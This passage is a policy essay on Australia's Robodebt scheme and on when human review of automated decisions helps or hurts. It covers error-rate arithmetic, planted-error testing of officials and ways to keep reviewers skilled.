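Compliance officers are meant to investigate such discrepancies and contact the people involved, but the scheme largely removed them from the process. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later found that the scheme's online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

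The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government defended it for almost three more years. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so roughly 81% came after these problems were apparent. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, and that repayments and compensation will cost the government A$2.4 billion.

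A person who asked for payslips would have caught many of these mistakes, but an official ordered to apply the averaging rule would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Australia lacked someone able to stop the rule. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner, who was dismayed that officials colluded to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis and that the ombudsman and the appeals tribunal did so little to hinder it.

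The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

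### When a person makes a good system worse

Robodebt is an argument against bad automation, but it provides little evidence about systems that decide better than officials do. Adding a person to such a system can increase mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better.

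It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 1% wrong, which is 100 mistakes. Officials review every case and correct 39% of the mistakes, the rate at which participants fixed silent defects. They also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The total is now

100 − 39 + 99 = 160 mistakes

so the review has added 60. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes that officials correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they spoil, reviewing reduces mistakes only when

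*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If a system is wrong 10% of the time and officials correct 39% of its mistakes, they do more harm than good once they also overturn more than 4.3% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.4%. As the system improves, officials therefore have to be more careful about overruling it, while getting less practice.

This is a strong argument against letting officials overrule a good system on a hunch, but an agency can let them overrule it in only one direction. If officials can withdraw the system's fraud accusations but can't make new ones, their review can't add false accusations, though it may let some fraud through. That suits decisions where accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a guilty one.

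People also help more when they know something the system doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study by Shao and colleagues in which people and AI agents working together improved performance, and notes that people can contribute their own preferences, context and expertise. For example, a benefits official is more likely to add something by phoning the claimant than by only rereading the file the system has already read. The official may learn from the call that two people with the same name have had their files mixed up.

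Withholding also causes delay. If 200 new cases arrive each day and officials can decide 100, 2,000 people are waiting after 20 working days, and the next person to join the queue will wait another 20. Managers will be tempted to halve the time officials spend on each case. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but an official with half the time will probably check less. An agency that can't pay for enough officials to check properly may do better to let the system decide more of the low-risk cases, so that officials have time for accusations of fraud.

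### Making a limit last

Few of the usual proposals for protecting a limit have evidence behind them. The best supported is testing officials with planted errors, which directly measures whether they are still checking. It is less clear whether this also makes them more careful. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). They caught half of the defects that came directly after a failure and 9% when one correct task came in between, but the 9% figure is based on only 11 tasks by six people. If a failure does make people more careful, the effect seems to wear off quickly, so an agency would have to plant errors often.

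Showing officials their results may work better. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw the results of their first three tasks, and 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because nobody did a second round without seeing results first.

Planted errors would also make published override rates more useful. Nobody appears to have tested whether publishing these rates makes officials more careful, and a low rate is ambiguous on its own. But suppose officials correct 400 of the system's 100,000 decisions and catch 40 of 100 planted errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the system made about

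400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 mistakes

and officials missed 600 of them. With only 100 planted errors, the catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the number missed could be between about 400 and 930. Even that range tells the public far more than an override rate of 0.4%.

Some evidence supports protecting skilled staff. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An agency should therefore keep people who know how to investigate fraud, and can't replace them with people who are only good at using the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to notice fatigue and preserving their skills in the work itself. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has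 shown that they keep overseers competent for five years. To preserve skills, the agency could try having officials decide one case in ten without seeing the system's recommendation, which would also show how often officials and the system disagree.

No experimental evidence supports requiring a reason for lifting a limit. Green proposes a similar requirement for adopting an algorithm. Before using the system, an agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. Robodebt suggests that the approval matters as much as the document, because officials who hid legal doubts from their own government could also have written a misleading justification. The agency should still ask for a reason when somebody wants to lift the limit. It should be careful about asking for one each time an official overrules the system, because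 the labelling experiment suggests that people let mistakes stand when correcting them takes extra effort.

Review dates are also untested, and they could weaken a limit as easily as protect it. A fixed date stops an outdated limit from wasting money for years, but it also gives everyone who wants to cut the budget a day to prepare for. If the limit lapses on that date unless the minister renews it, a busy minister can end it by doing nothing. The agency should instead write the rule so that the limit continues until the minister publicly decides to lift it.
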